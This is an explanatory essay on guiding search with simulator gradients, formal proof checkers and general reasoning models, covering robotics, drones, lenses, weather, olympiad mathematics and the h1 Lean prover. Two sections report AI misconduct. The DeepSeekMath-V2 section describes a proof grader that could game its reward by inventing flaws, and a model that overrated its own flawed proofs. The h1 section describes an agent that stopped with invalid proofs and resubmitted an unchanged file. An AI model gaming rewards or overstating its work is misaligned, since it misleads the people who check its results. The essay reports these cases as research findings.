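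Without a differentiable simulator, a program can estimate the slopes by changing one number at a time and rerunning the simulation. For n numbers this takes n + 1 runs, or 100,001 for a policy with 100,000 weights. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the backward pass through its simulator took about twice as long as the forward pass, so computing all the slopes took about as long as three runs. The gradient adds proportionally less time in a newer simulator. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) simulates 4,096 copies of a humanoid robot on one GPU, and computing the gradient increases the time for one control step from 1.21 to 1.78 milliseconds.

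The backward pass also takes memory, because it needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. If a simulator stores 10 KB per robot at each step, simulating 4,096 robots takes 41 GB for 1,000 steps and 2.6 GB for 64 steps.

### When every slope is zero

Some goals have no useful slope in any single run. Suppose a throw succeeds if θ + w is above 0 and fails otherwise, where θ is a setting the search can change and w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average success rate is Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and θ = −1, 15.9% of throws succeed. Raising θ to −0.9 increases this to 18.4%, so the average success rate does have a slope, about 0.24 at θ = −1.

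But a tiny change in θ almost never turns a particular failure into a success, so the derivative of each run's outcome is 0, and the average over a million runs is also 0. A gradient search would stop at θ = −1 even though a higher setting is better.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how simulator gradients can mislead. A method that uses only the results of runs still works here. It multiplies each result (1 or 0) by that run's noise, averages the products and divides by σ². In 1,000 throws, about 159 succeed, and their noise averages about 1.53. The estimate is therefore 159 × 1.53 / 1,000, or about 0.24, which is correct. Most reinforcement learning for robots, including the widely used method PPO, estimates gradients from sampled results in a similar way.

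Such jumps occur whenever a robot touches something. A foot lands on a step or misses it, and a box sticks to the floor or starts to slide. Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, for instance by treating the ground as a very stiff spring. This makes the derivative correct on average but doesn't help much in practice. If the ramp in the throwing example is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, but only about one throw in 4,000 lands on it. A batch of 100 throws has a 98% chance of missing the ramp and giving an estimate of 0. If one throw lands on it, the estimate is 10. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". A wrong estimate looks reliable because the samples usually agree.

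In one experiment, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. The gradient search kept changing the ball's path until it missed the bar, and then couldn't recover. A search based on sampled results found a safe solution. In another experiment, one block had to push a second block to a target. Gradient search worked better when the simulator modelled contact as a soft spring, but sampling worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer.

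### Long simulations

The backward pass multiplies the slope by another factor at every step. In the boat example the factor is 0.5, so the effect of early pushes fades. If each step amplifies small changes by 10%, the slope grows 21-fold over 32 steps and about 10⁴¹-fold over 1,000. Slopes grow like this in chaotic systems such as a double pendulum, where a tiny difference at the start leads to very different motion later. On a humanoid walking task with 1,000 steps, Xu and colleagues measured a gradient magnitude above one million.

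Suh and colleagues conclude that gradients from simulators help when the system is smooth and its slopes are moderate, but can do harm when it has jumps, stiff contacts or chaos. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the original experiments and confirmed that jumps cause these failures. They then tested standard walking and hopping tasks, with contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer than in earlier work. The main problem in these tasks was noisy gradients, and a method designed to detect jumps did no better than one that only reduced noise. Jumps may therefore matter less in common robot benchmarks than Suh's examples suggest.

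### Making the gradient usable

One remedy is to smooth the physics. A developer can add random noise and average over many runs, or replace hard contact with a force that grows gradually as two objects approach. Smoothing gives useful gradients but makes the simulated physics slightly different from the original. The result can still be accurate enough to train a working policy. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that walked without further training after its policy had learned in a simulator with smoothed contact.

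Another approach is to compute gradients over short stretches of the simulation. Xu and colleagues' method, SHAC, divides a task of 1,000 steps into windows of about 32 steps and computes gradients only within each window. A policy trained only on the reward within each window might lunge forward to gain speed and fall over just after the window ends. SHAC therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from the state at the end of the window, and adds this prediction to the reward. The critic is smooth, so its gradient is also useful for training the policy. Without the critic, the method failed to learn a reasonable policy on any of the four main tasks.

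SHAC's largest advantage came on a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles. It took about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulation steps to reach the reward that PPO reached after more than ten hours. PPO needed over 17 times as long and 382 times as many steps. The time saving is much smaller than the step saving because each step with a gradient takes longer and SHAC also has to train its networks.

A search can also mix the gradient g₁ from the simulator with an estimate g₀ from sampled results:

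g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, with α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁),

where V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the two estimates. If the sampled estimate has nine times the variance, the simulator's gradient gets 90% of the weight. But in the throwing example every derivative is 0, so V₁ is also 0 and the formula puts all the weight on the wrong answer. Suh and colleagues reduce α when the two estimates disagree too much. Their rule needs a threshold, and across the experiments that Onoda and colleagues ran, suitable thresholds ranged from 0.005 to 100 million. Onoda's group instead tests whether the slopes vary as much as the scores imply they should. If a batch contains both successes and failures but every slope is 0, the test fails and the search uses only the sampled estimate. The same settings worked across all the experiments with jumps.

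### Training a humanoid in 20 minutes

Lu and Chen found that SHAC's gradients exploded when it was used on a humanoid with detailed contact physics. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 motorized joints, to imitate 40 recordings of human motion. Every SHAC run stopped within minutes because its gradients exceeded a safety limit. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025), by contrast, describes SHAC as having largely solved the problem of exploding gradients.

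The cause was usually a single very large slope. In one run, the largest of the 131,072 slopes in a batch was 2.2 billion times the median. SHAC limits the size of the whole gradient, so shrinking it to a safe size would have reduced all the other slopes to almost nothing. Lu and Chen's method, ∇Mimic, instead limits each slope to three times the median. It also reuses every simulated window for several policy updates.

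The table shows scores after equal training time on the same type of GPU, where 1 is the maximum tracking reward. The SHAC runs used a relaxed safety limit so they could continue.

| Training time | ∇Mimic | SHAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.824 | 0.724 | 0.465 |
| 1 hour | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.529 |
| 2 hours | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.641 |
| 3 hours | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.638 |

PPO reached 0.70 after six hours. Its figures come from one run, while the others are averages of three, but the gap is far larger than the differences between ∇Mimic runs.

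SuperMimic, the strongest competing method, also used gradients. It trains a neural network to imitate the simulator, then takes gradients from the network because they are smooth and quick to compute. Its developers report a score of 0.82 within 1.2 hours, on a different GPU from the one used for ∇Mimic, which reached the same score in 20 minutes. Lu and Chen estimate that SuperMimic needed about 41,000 updates at 0.1 seconds each, while ∇Mimic needed 3,200 at 0.37 seconds each.

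Lu and Chen tested their policies only in simulation, and their simulator supports only this robot on flat ground. Other groups have moved gradient-trained policies to real robots. *DiffContact* (2026) reports that one simulated run per update was enough to learn walking policies that worked directly on hardware. But according to *Bundled Contact Gradients*, PPO is still the dominant method for contact-heavy tasks because it tolerates jumps in the physics.

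Software support is also limited. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo's MJX version, DiffTaichi and Nvidia's Warp and Newton as current simulators that provide derivatives, but not all of them handle contact fully. Lu and Chen report that, for their robot, MJX offered only forward-mode derivatives, which are inefficient with many parameters. Newton's differentiable mode ignores changes in the direction of contact. MuJoCo Warp, a popular GPU version of MuJoCo, had no gradients in any official release, and an unofficial addition that provided them took 11.5 times as long as Lu and Chen's simulator to compute a step and its gradient.

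### Drones

A drone in free flight touches nothing, so its motion is smooth and gradients work well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, trained policies for four tasks with PPO and with gradients through the simulator, using the same rewards and network designs:

| Task | Steps, PPO | Steps, gradient | Time, PPO | Time, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 50 million | 10 million | 2,500 s | 750 s |
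| Landing | 100 million | 10 million | 5,000 s | 750 s |
| Following a path | 50 million | 20 million | 2,500 s | 800 s |
| Racing through gates | 100 million | 50 million | 6,600 s | 2,500 s |

The gradient method also reached higher rewards than PPO on all four tasks. PPO had a learning rate a tenth as high and only 100 simulated drones in parallel, so a different set-up might narrow the gap. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), a paper on outdoor drone navigation, SHAC learned the task but PPO failed to, despite careful tuning.

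The trained policies can be small enough to run on a $21 computer. In *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), drones used such a policy to fly through cluttered spaces, alone and in swarms. The drones in a swarm avoided one another without communicating, although the training included no reward for cooperation.

The reward must also have a slope. A reward for flying a drone through a gate is another step function, so a developer has to reward something gradual, such as progress towards the gate. *DiffAero* (2025) reports that good differentiable rewards are hard to design and suggests hybrids like SHAC, in which the critic can learn from rewards that have no slope.

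### Lenses and weather

Lens designers have long used gradients. A simulator traces rays through the glass and measures how tightly they converge on the sensor. Each glass surface has four adjustable numbers (its curvature, its width, the distance to the next surface and the refractive index of the material behind it), so a lens with 12 surfaces has 48. *Recovery-Oriented Optical System Design Based on Fisher Information* (2026) uses differentiable ray tracing to optimize both a lens and how well it supports image reconstruction.

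Gradients can't be used to decide whether to add another piece of glass to a lens, because the number of pieces must be a whole number. *Automated design of compound lenses with discrete-continuous optimization* (Teh, Vicini and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines gradients with random changes to the number and type of pieces. The system improves a lens by gradient steps, and the less a step helps, the more likely the system is to stop and try a new structure. It then adds, removes or replaces pieces while preserving the path of rays near the centre of the lens, so the new design starts out roughly in focus.

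Starting from a Nikon lens released in 1962, the system found a design with image quality comparable to that of an expert-designed Canon lens from 1980. A more standard sampling method, which adds random noise to every gradient step, worked poorly because lenses with four or more pieces are so sensitive that the noise almost always ruined them.

The same approach could work in other searches, with a language model proposing a structure and gradient descent setting its numerical parameters. Some methods for designing neural networks use gradient descent to choose the structure too, by blending the possible structures into a weighted mixture and adjusting the weights.

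In weather forecasting, developers use gradients to improve the simulator itself. Conventional models solve equations for large-scale air movements but need approximate rules for small processes such as cloud formation. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) presents NeuralGCM, which replaces those rules with a neural network. Developers train the network by comparing the model's forecasts with recorded weather and sending the error backwards through the physics, which requires a differentiable solver. In *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2025), Zhang, Rao and colleagues use NeuralGCM to predict past cyclone seasons and explain that it runs on JAX, a library that computes derivatives automatically.

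For forecasts of up to 15 days, NeuralGCM was competitive with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. It took orders of magnitude less computation than conventional models. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a version trained on satellite measurements of rainfall. This version substantially outperformed the European ensemble on rain, though at a resolution too low for most practical forecasts. To get a stable model, its developers trained several from different random starting points and kept the most stable one. Both models were compared with physics-based forecasts, so the results don't show how much worse a network trained by sampling would have been.

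### The optimum of the simulator

A gradient gives a search much more guidance than Lean's yes-or-no answer, but it certifies nothing. A slope of zero means only that no small change would help. When Xu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" with gradients but no critic, it learned to lean forward and stand still. Any slight change lowered its score, although walking would have scored far higher.

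The best design in the simulator may also be wrong for the real world. If a simulator leaves out air resistance, a gradient search for the longest throw from ground level will settle on 45 degrees, although a real ball usually travels farther at a lower angle. More computation only brings the search closer to 45 degrees. A proof in Lean also depends on its specification, but anyone can read the specification. An error in a simulator can be a slightly wrong number among thousands, and engineers may not discover it until they test a real robot and it falls.

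Sun and colleagues therefore worked hard to match their simulator to their drones. They weighed the drones, measured the motors' thrust on a test stand and calculated how the mass was distributed, with an error of up to 10%. They also measured the delay between a command and the drone's response, which was about 90 milliseconds with the controlling computer on the ground and under 30 milliseconds with it on board. Policies trained without this delay can make a real drone oscillate or crash. For tasks that use a camera, the group added noise to the simulated images. The policies then flew real drones without further training.

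Another approach is to keep correcting the simulator during use. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone flies with its current policy and records what happens. The system learns part of its dynamics model from such data and uses the model to improve the policy by gradient. Then the drone flies again.

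## The case for general models with few built-in constraints

People have to build a language, a library of definitions, a scoring program or a simulator before a search can use types, Lean, a score or a gradient. Some AI researchers expect most of that work to be wasted because a stronger general model will soon do better without it. They would rather put the effort into training models and giving them more computing time on each problem.

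### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, points out that researchers usually plan as if the available computation were fixed, although its cost has fallen exponentially for decades. He sees the same four steps throughout 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
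2. This helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computation for search and learning.

In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

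Sutton considers search one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation, but he objects to programs that contain what people have already discovered. He wants developers to build in only "meta-methods" for making discoveries. By this standard µCUTLASS is suspect, because Nvidia's engineers decided which choices matter in a GPU kernel. DreamCoder, which builds its own library of operations, is closer to what he recommends. Lean's proof kernel contains the rules of logic but no ideas about how to find a proof. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing itself still needs the rules of Go.

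Cheaper computation alone doesn't make built-in knowledge obsolete. If a hand-written rule makes a search ten times as efficient, it still does so when computation becomes a thousand times cheaper. The argument therefore depends on the third step. A rule can block good answers, as the incomplete TypeScript constraint did when it cut Qwen's score by ten points. It can also become redundant when models learn it themselves, as they did with the grammar of programming languages.

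### OpenAI's programming contest

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a model that used a hand-made search strategy with a later model that didn't. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem.

The first system, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training in programming. Engineers split each problem into its scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 solutions for each subtask. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs. The system ran the solutions on 256 of these inputs and grouped solutions that produced identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, with weights that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests.

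The later model, o3, received each whole problem in a single prompt and wrote 1,024 solutions. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

| System | Choice of submissions | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-made strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 396 |

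A gold medal required about 360 points. The o1-ioi model wrote solutions good enough for gold, but the hand-made strategy for choosing among them gained only 57 of the 206 points that separated a random choice from submitting everything.

During training, o3 had learned to do some of this checking itself, though nobody had programmed it to. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both on small inputs and compared the results.

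The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-made strategy. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest but ran o3 afterwards, and o3 had more training and newer data. OpenAI also didn't report a score for o3 with the strategy, which might have raised its score further.

Designed strategies have remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped and ranked solutions in much the same way. This gave gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, a gold-level score on the 2025 contest. The specially trained models in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still use a designed loop to refine their solutions.

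### Proofs in ordinary language

Formal systems once had a clear lead in olympiad mathematics. The blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that none of the general reasoning models its author had tried could solve more than the easiest problem in ordinary language. In July 2025 two companies reached gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, and in 2026 general models began to solve research problems this way.

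| System and problems | Design | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI experimental model, 2025 olympiad | General reasoning model without tools or internet | 35 of 42 points | Former olympiad medallists |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | Reasoning model writing ordinary proofs | 35 of 42 points | The olympiad's official graders |
| OpenAI internal model, First Proof, 2026 | Ordinary proofs | About 5 of 10 | Experts |
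| Google's Aletheia, First Proof, 2026 | Deep Think in a loop that writes, checks and revises proofs | 6 of 10 | A majority of expert assessors |
| OpenAI internal model, unit distances, 2026 | General reasoning model without a search designed for mathematics | Disproof of a conjecture from 1946 | Nine outside mathematicians |

The scores and judges for the olympiad and First Proof come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI's Alexander Wei says in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the company's model worked in the same two 4.5-hour sessions as the human contestants. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems for AlphaProof, and AlphaProof took up to three days on one of them.

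In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objects that companies often generate many solutions and submit the best, which human contestants can't do. She also quotes the olympiad's president, who said the olympiad "cannot validate the methods" or the amount of computation. Formal systems had improved too, and the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the same six problems.

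First Proof was a harder test because its answers weren't on the internet. Mathematicians chose ten questions they had solved in their own research but not published. According to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, they released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later.

The unit distance problem is stronger evidence because nobody knew the answer. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. A line of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, so each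 doubling of n adds about 1% to the number of pairs per point.

The construction uses algebraic number theory, which few people would have thought to include in a language for searching plane geometry. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explained that people had missed it because finding it required them to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, try to extend Erdős's own construction to other number systems, and know a specialized part of number theory. A restricted language helps only if its designer knows roughly where the answer lies, and here the experts had been looking elsewhere.

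OpenAI's staff first checked the proof with the help of AI tools. The nine outside mathematicians then wrote a shorter, more general version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes that version and their comments.

### Training a model to check its own proofs

If only people can judge proofs in ordinary language, a model can't practise on millions of them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade them. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader had to list a proof's problems and predict its score, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was to the expert's score.

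A grader could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it reported did not exist. The group therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment made up 24%. The model could earn 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof if it correctly identified the flaw, but nothing if it rated the proof correct. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes.

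For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs using the criticisms from those checks and stopped when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

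Repeated checks are powerful if their mistakes are independent. If each check has a 10% chance of catching an error, the error has about a 0.1% chance of surviving 64 checks. But the same model wrote and checked these proofs, so it may have missed the same error every time. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, but this doesn't show how many wrong proofs would also have passed.

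### How often model graders are wrong

Liu gives error rates for several ways of checking proofs, including the two-agent method of Nie and colleagues, which Liu helped develop. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was weak for the task.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify benchmark | First Proof problems |
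|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Search for errors, then confirm them | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained confirming agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On the First Proof problems, the best method still accepted 38% of the invalid proofs. If a model wrote 100 proofs of similar difficulty and ten were valid, this method would accept nine or ten of the valid proofs and about 34 of the invalid ones.

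In other tests, models also made many mistakes when judging research-level proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model had judged correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly judged an average of 16 out of 21 proofs when it read each one as a whole.

Stronger models can all miss the same error too. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. The two-agent method then found an error, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

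### Problems that nobody can specify

Supporters of general models can accept these error rates and still argue that formal tools cover too little. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to make its checkout page less confusing. A property test can check that the page still charges the right amount, and a scoring program can measure how fast it loads, but neither measures whether customers find it clearer. A search that relies on these tools may produce a faster page that is just as confusing, whereas a general model can at least try to make the page clearer.

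Mathematics has the same difficulty in work other than proving stated theorems. *From Solvers to Research* notes that research also involves choosing questions, inventing definitions and connecting results. Lean can't check whether a definition is useful.

OpenAI's contest paper reports how models performed on 65 software projects from HackerRank Astra, a benchmark that doesn't show the model any test cases. A hand-made strategy that filters solutions with visible tests can't be used here, but o1 still completed 63.9% of the projects on its first attempt. OpenAI could measure this only because the benchmark had hidden tests.

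The coverage argument is hard to confirm because it is hard to measure how well a general model does where nobody can check its answers. Training is also harder there. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who lists "unclear rewards" among the obstacles to autonomous research by AI.

A narrow request can also confine a model that works in ordinary language. Liu describes an agent that was asked to prove or disprove a conjecture about the zeros of certain polynomials. It found a counterexample in about five hours but didn't notice that its construction was relevant to a second conjecture about the same polynomials. Mathematicians then developed the construction further and used it to refute both conjectures.

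### Cheap proofs that are expensive to read

Supporters of formal checking reply that better models make a reliable checker more valuable. Riehl found that models' arguments tended to be correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of her field. As the obvious mistakes disappear, finding the remaining ones takes more expertise.

Suppose a model writes a long proof for $50, checking it takes $4,000 of an expert's time, and half the proofs are correct. By the earlier cost formula, each correct proof costs (50 + 4,000) / 0.5 = $8,100. If the model were free, this would fall only to $8,000. If the model were right 90% of the time, it would fall to $4,500, because the expert would still have to read every proof. Now suppose that writing the proof in Lean raises the model's cost to $500 but lowers the cost of checking to $100. If half the proofs are still correct, each correct proof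 costs $1,200.

Liu thinks verification is the step that takes the most effort in AI mathematics today. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that its model had written after attempting about 4,000 problems, and about half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. The two-agent checker found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

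Companies with strong general models have also turned to formal checkers. OpenAI published Lean proofs with all ten of the results it announced in August 2026, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code. The theorem prover h1, whose developers explicitly follow the bitter lesson, also uses Lean.

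## Whether imposed structure still pays as models get stronger

Researchers at Meta built the theorem prover h1 to test the bitter lesson on formal proofs. Many systems that pair a language model with Lean prescribe a workflow. They might make the model write a plan, split the theorem into lemmas and hand each lemma to a separate agent. h1 prescribes no workflow, but it still uses Lean to check whether the model has found a proof.

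A fair test needs the same model and the same budget on both sides, but published results rarely match on budget. According to *h1*, two earlier systems were both scored on what they solved in one attempt, but one allowed up to 16 revisions of a proof plan per attempt and the other allowed 50 rounds of work. Counting tokens doesn't make the budgets comparable, because a token the model writes can cost 100 times as much as one it rereads from a cache. The Meta group therefore compared systems by what their model calls would cost at public prices.

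### A loop without a workflow

h1 gives the model a Lean file that states a theorem without a proof, and repeats four steps:

1. The model edits the file in small steps. Lean compiles it after every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib by description, name or type, look up definitions, or test a fragment of a proof in a scratch area.
3. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate validator compares the theorem with the original and has Lean's proof kernel check the proof.
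4. If the validator rejects the proof, another call to a language model condenses the work so far into a summary of proven lemmas and failed approaches. The model continues from the current file with this summary.

The loop runs until the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. One successful attempt took 1,123 rounds.

In h1, the prompt advises the model to break hard proofs into lemmas, which is part of the strategy that other systems enforce, but the model can ignore this advice.

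### The same model with and without a workflow

Goedel-Architect builds a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, it solved 75.6% of PutnamBench's 672 competition problems in one attempt, at $0.44 per problem. h1 solved the same share with the same model at about $0.46 per problem, so the workflow made almost no difference at this budget.

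With a larger budget, h1 solved 598 problems at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each by making four attempts and starting from proofs in ordinary language. The detailed results list a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the Goedel-Architect run, so the two systems may not have used exactly the same models. h1's costs are also estimates, because Meta ran DeepSeek on its own machines and had to work out how many tokens would have come from the cache.

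Goedel-Architect had also tested a simple loop, which solved 54.5% of 200 problems with 32 attempts at each. With the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full set with one attempt at each. Comparing a workflow with a weak simple loop can make the workflow look more necessary than it is.

The Meta group compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on six research problems, all Erdős problems for which Google DeepMind had published separate success rates. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and h1 ran 16 times on each problem.

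| System | Attempts | Success rate on five problems | Average cost of a successful search | Success rate on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 1 | 76% | $317, plus AlphaProof | 71.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, simple agent | 3 | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |

The sixth problem is number 125, which the full system solved in half its attempts but h1 never solved because of its Lean timeouts. Leaving it out reverses the order of the top two systems, so the comparison supports the claim that h1 has similar success at lower cost on most problems, but not that it proves more. The costs also exclude failed searches. Including them raises h1's figure to $138, but Google DeepMind didn't publish the equivalent figure for its systems.

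Stronger models did much better in the same loop. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the PutnamBench problems in a single run, at $9.17 per problem. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above PhD qualifying exam level, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 per problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. The group ran h1 on 236 open targets from this collection, and it settled eight, including variants of Erdős problems 138 and 337.

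### Where a workflow still helped

MerLean, which breaks theorems down recursively, kept a small lead over h1 on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. These are the results without a time limit:

| Model | h1 | MerLean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | not tested |

A lead of one theorem could easily be luck, since h1 solved between six and eight theorems in each of four runs with the older Opus 4.6. But the workflow seems to have made a difference on one theorem about groups. MerLean proved it in just over three hours by splitting it into 32 parts, while eleven h1 attempts failed at a combined cost of $6,000.

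h1 did prove that theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Meta group expects newer models to keep learning the strategies that workflows prescribe, and takes this as an example. But MerLean would probably improve with a newer model as well, and the empty cells in the table are the ones that would show whether its lead disappears.

Workflows can also save time. Numina, which combines several models and used a special workflow for the hardest problem, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 3,889 minutes of total running time. h1, using only GPT-5.2, took 9,636 minutes but cost $565, compared with Numina's budget of $1,800. Some of Numina's models may simply have been faster.

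### An efficient interface to Lean

AxProverBase is also a simple loop, but it has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. The table shows how many of 100 PutnamBench problems Gemini 3 Flash solved in different harnesses, with a limit of $20 per problem.

| Harness | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AxProverBase | 18 |
| h1 with file editing only | 49 |
| h1 with all its tools | 69 |
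| h1, at most 1 turn between summaries | 50 |
| h1, at most 10 turns between summaries | 72 |
| h1, at most 200 turns between summaries | 60 |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so the gap between 69 and 72 could easily be chance, but the gap between 18 and 69 is far too large for chance to explain.

On one problem, AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 versions of a proof without solving it. Of these, 175 failed because they imported a library file incorrectly, and 84 because of syntax errors. h1 solved the problem for $0.15 with 20 small edits, three scratch tests and one submission.

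h1 prevents import errors by loading all of Mathlib in advance and undoing any edit that breaks the imports. This is a built-in restriction, and its value depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations began with a bad import. With Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.6% did, so the same restriction would have gained almost nothing.

The choice of tools mattered less. Removing any one tool from the full set reduced the number of problems solved by at most four, and adding one search tool or the scratch area to the basic version closed most of the gap with the full set. The model needs some way to look things up and test ideas, but several tools can provide that.

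How often a model summarizes its work affects both cost and quality. A model that continues in the same context can reread its earlier work from the cache, typically at a tenth of the normal input price. Summarizing after every turn loses this discount. After 200 turns without a summary, rereading is still cheap, but the long context makes the model less productive.

The loop also has to keep the model working on the problem. On FATE-X, Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It solved 73 when Claude Code used h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. On one problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools resubmitted an unchanged file 170 times, while h1 edited its file after each of 17 failures and then solved it.

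Opus 4.8 still needed the validator. The Meta group looked at 30 problems that h1 solved but on which the ordinary version of Claude Code stopped without a valid proof. In 28 of them, the model left a file that the validator rejected.

### How masking distorts a model

Masking, the step in constrained decoding that blocks forbidden tokens, guarantees a valid form but can greatly change which valid answer the model gives.

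Suppose the only valid strings are "ab", "ba" and "bb". A model starts with "a" 90% of the time, but follows it with "b" only 1% of those times. After an initial "b", it picks "a" or "b" equally often.

| String | Model without masking | Model with masking | Model's own distribution over valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ab | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| ba | 5% | 5% | 45.9% |
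| bb | 5% | 5% | 45.9% |

Masking allows an initial "a" because a valid string can start with it, but then blocks a second "a". The model has to write "b", which it would otherwise have done only one time in a hundred, so a string it almost never writes without the mask becomes its usual answer.

The last column shows what would happen if the model wrote complete strings and a program discarded every aa. Of all the strings, 10.9% are valid, so one that the model writes 0.9% of the time makes up about 8.3% of the valid ones (0.9 / 10.9). This method gives the right proportions but takes about nine attempts per valid string, and for a long program it could take billions.

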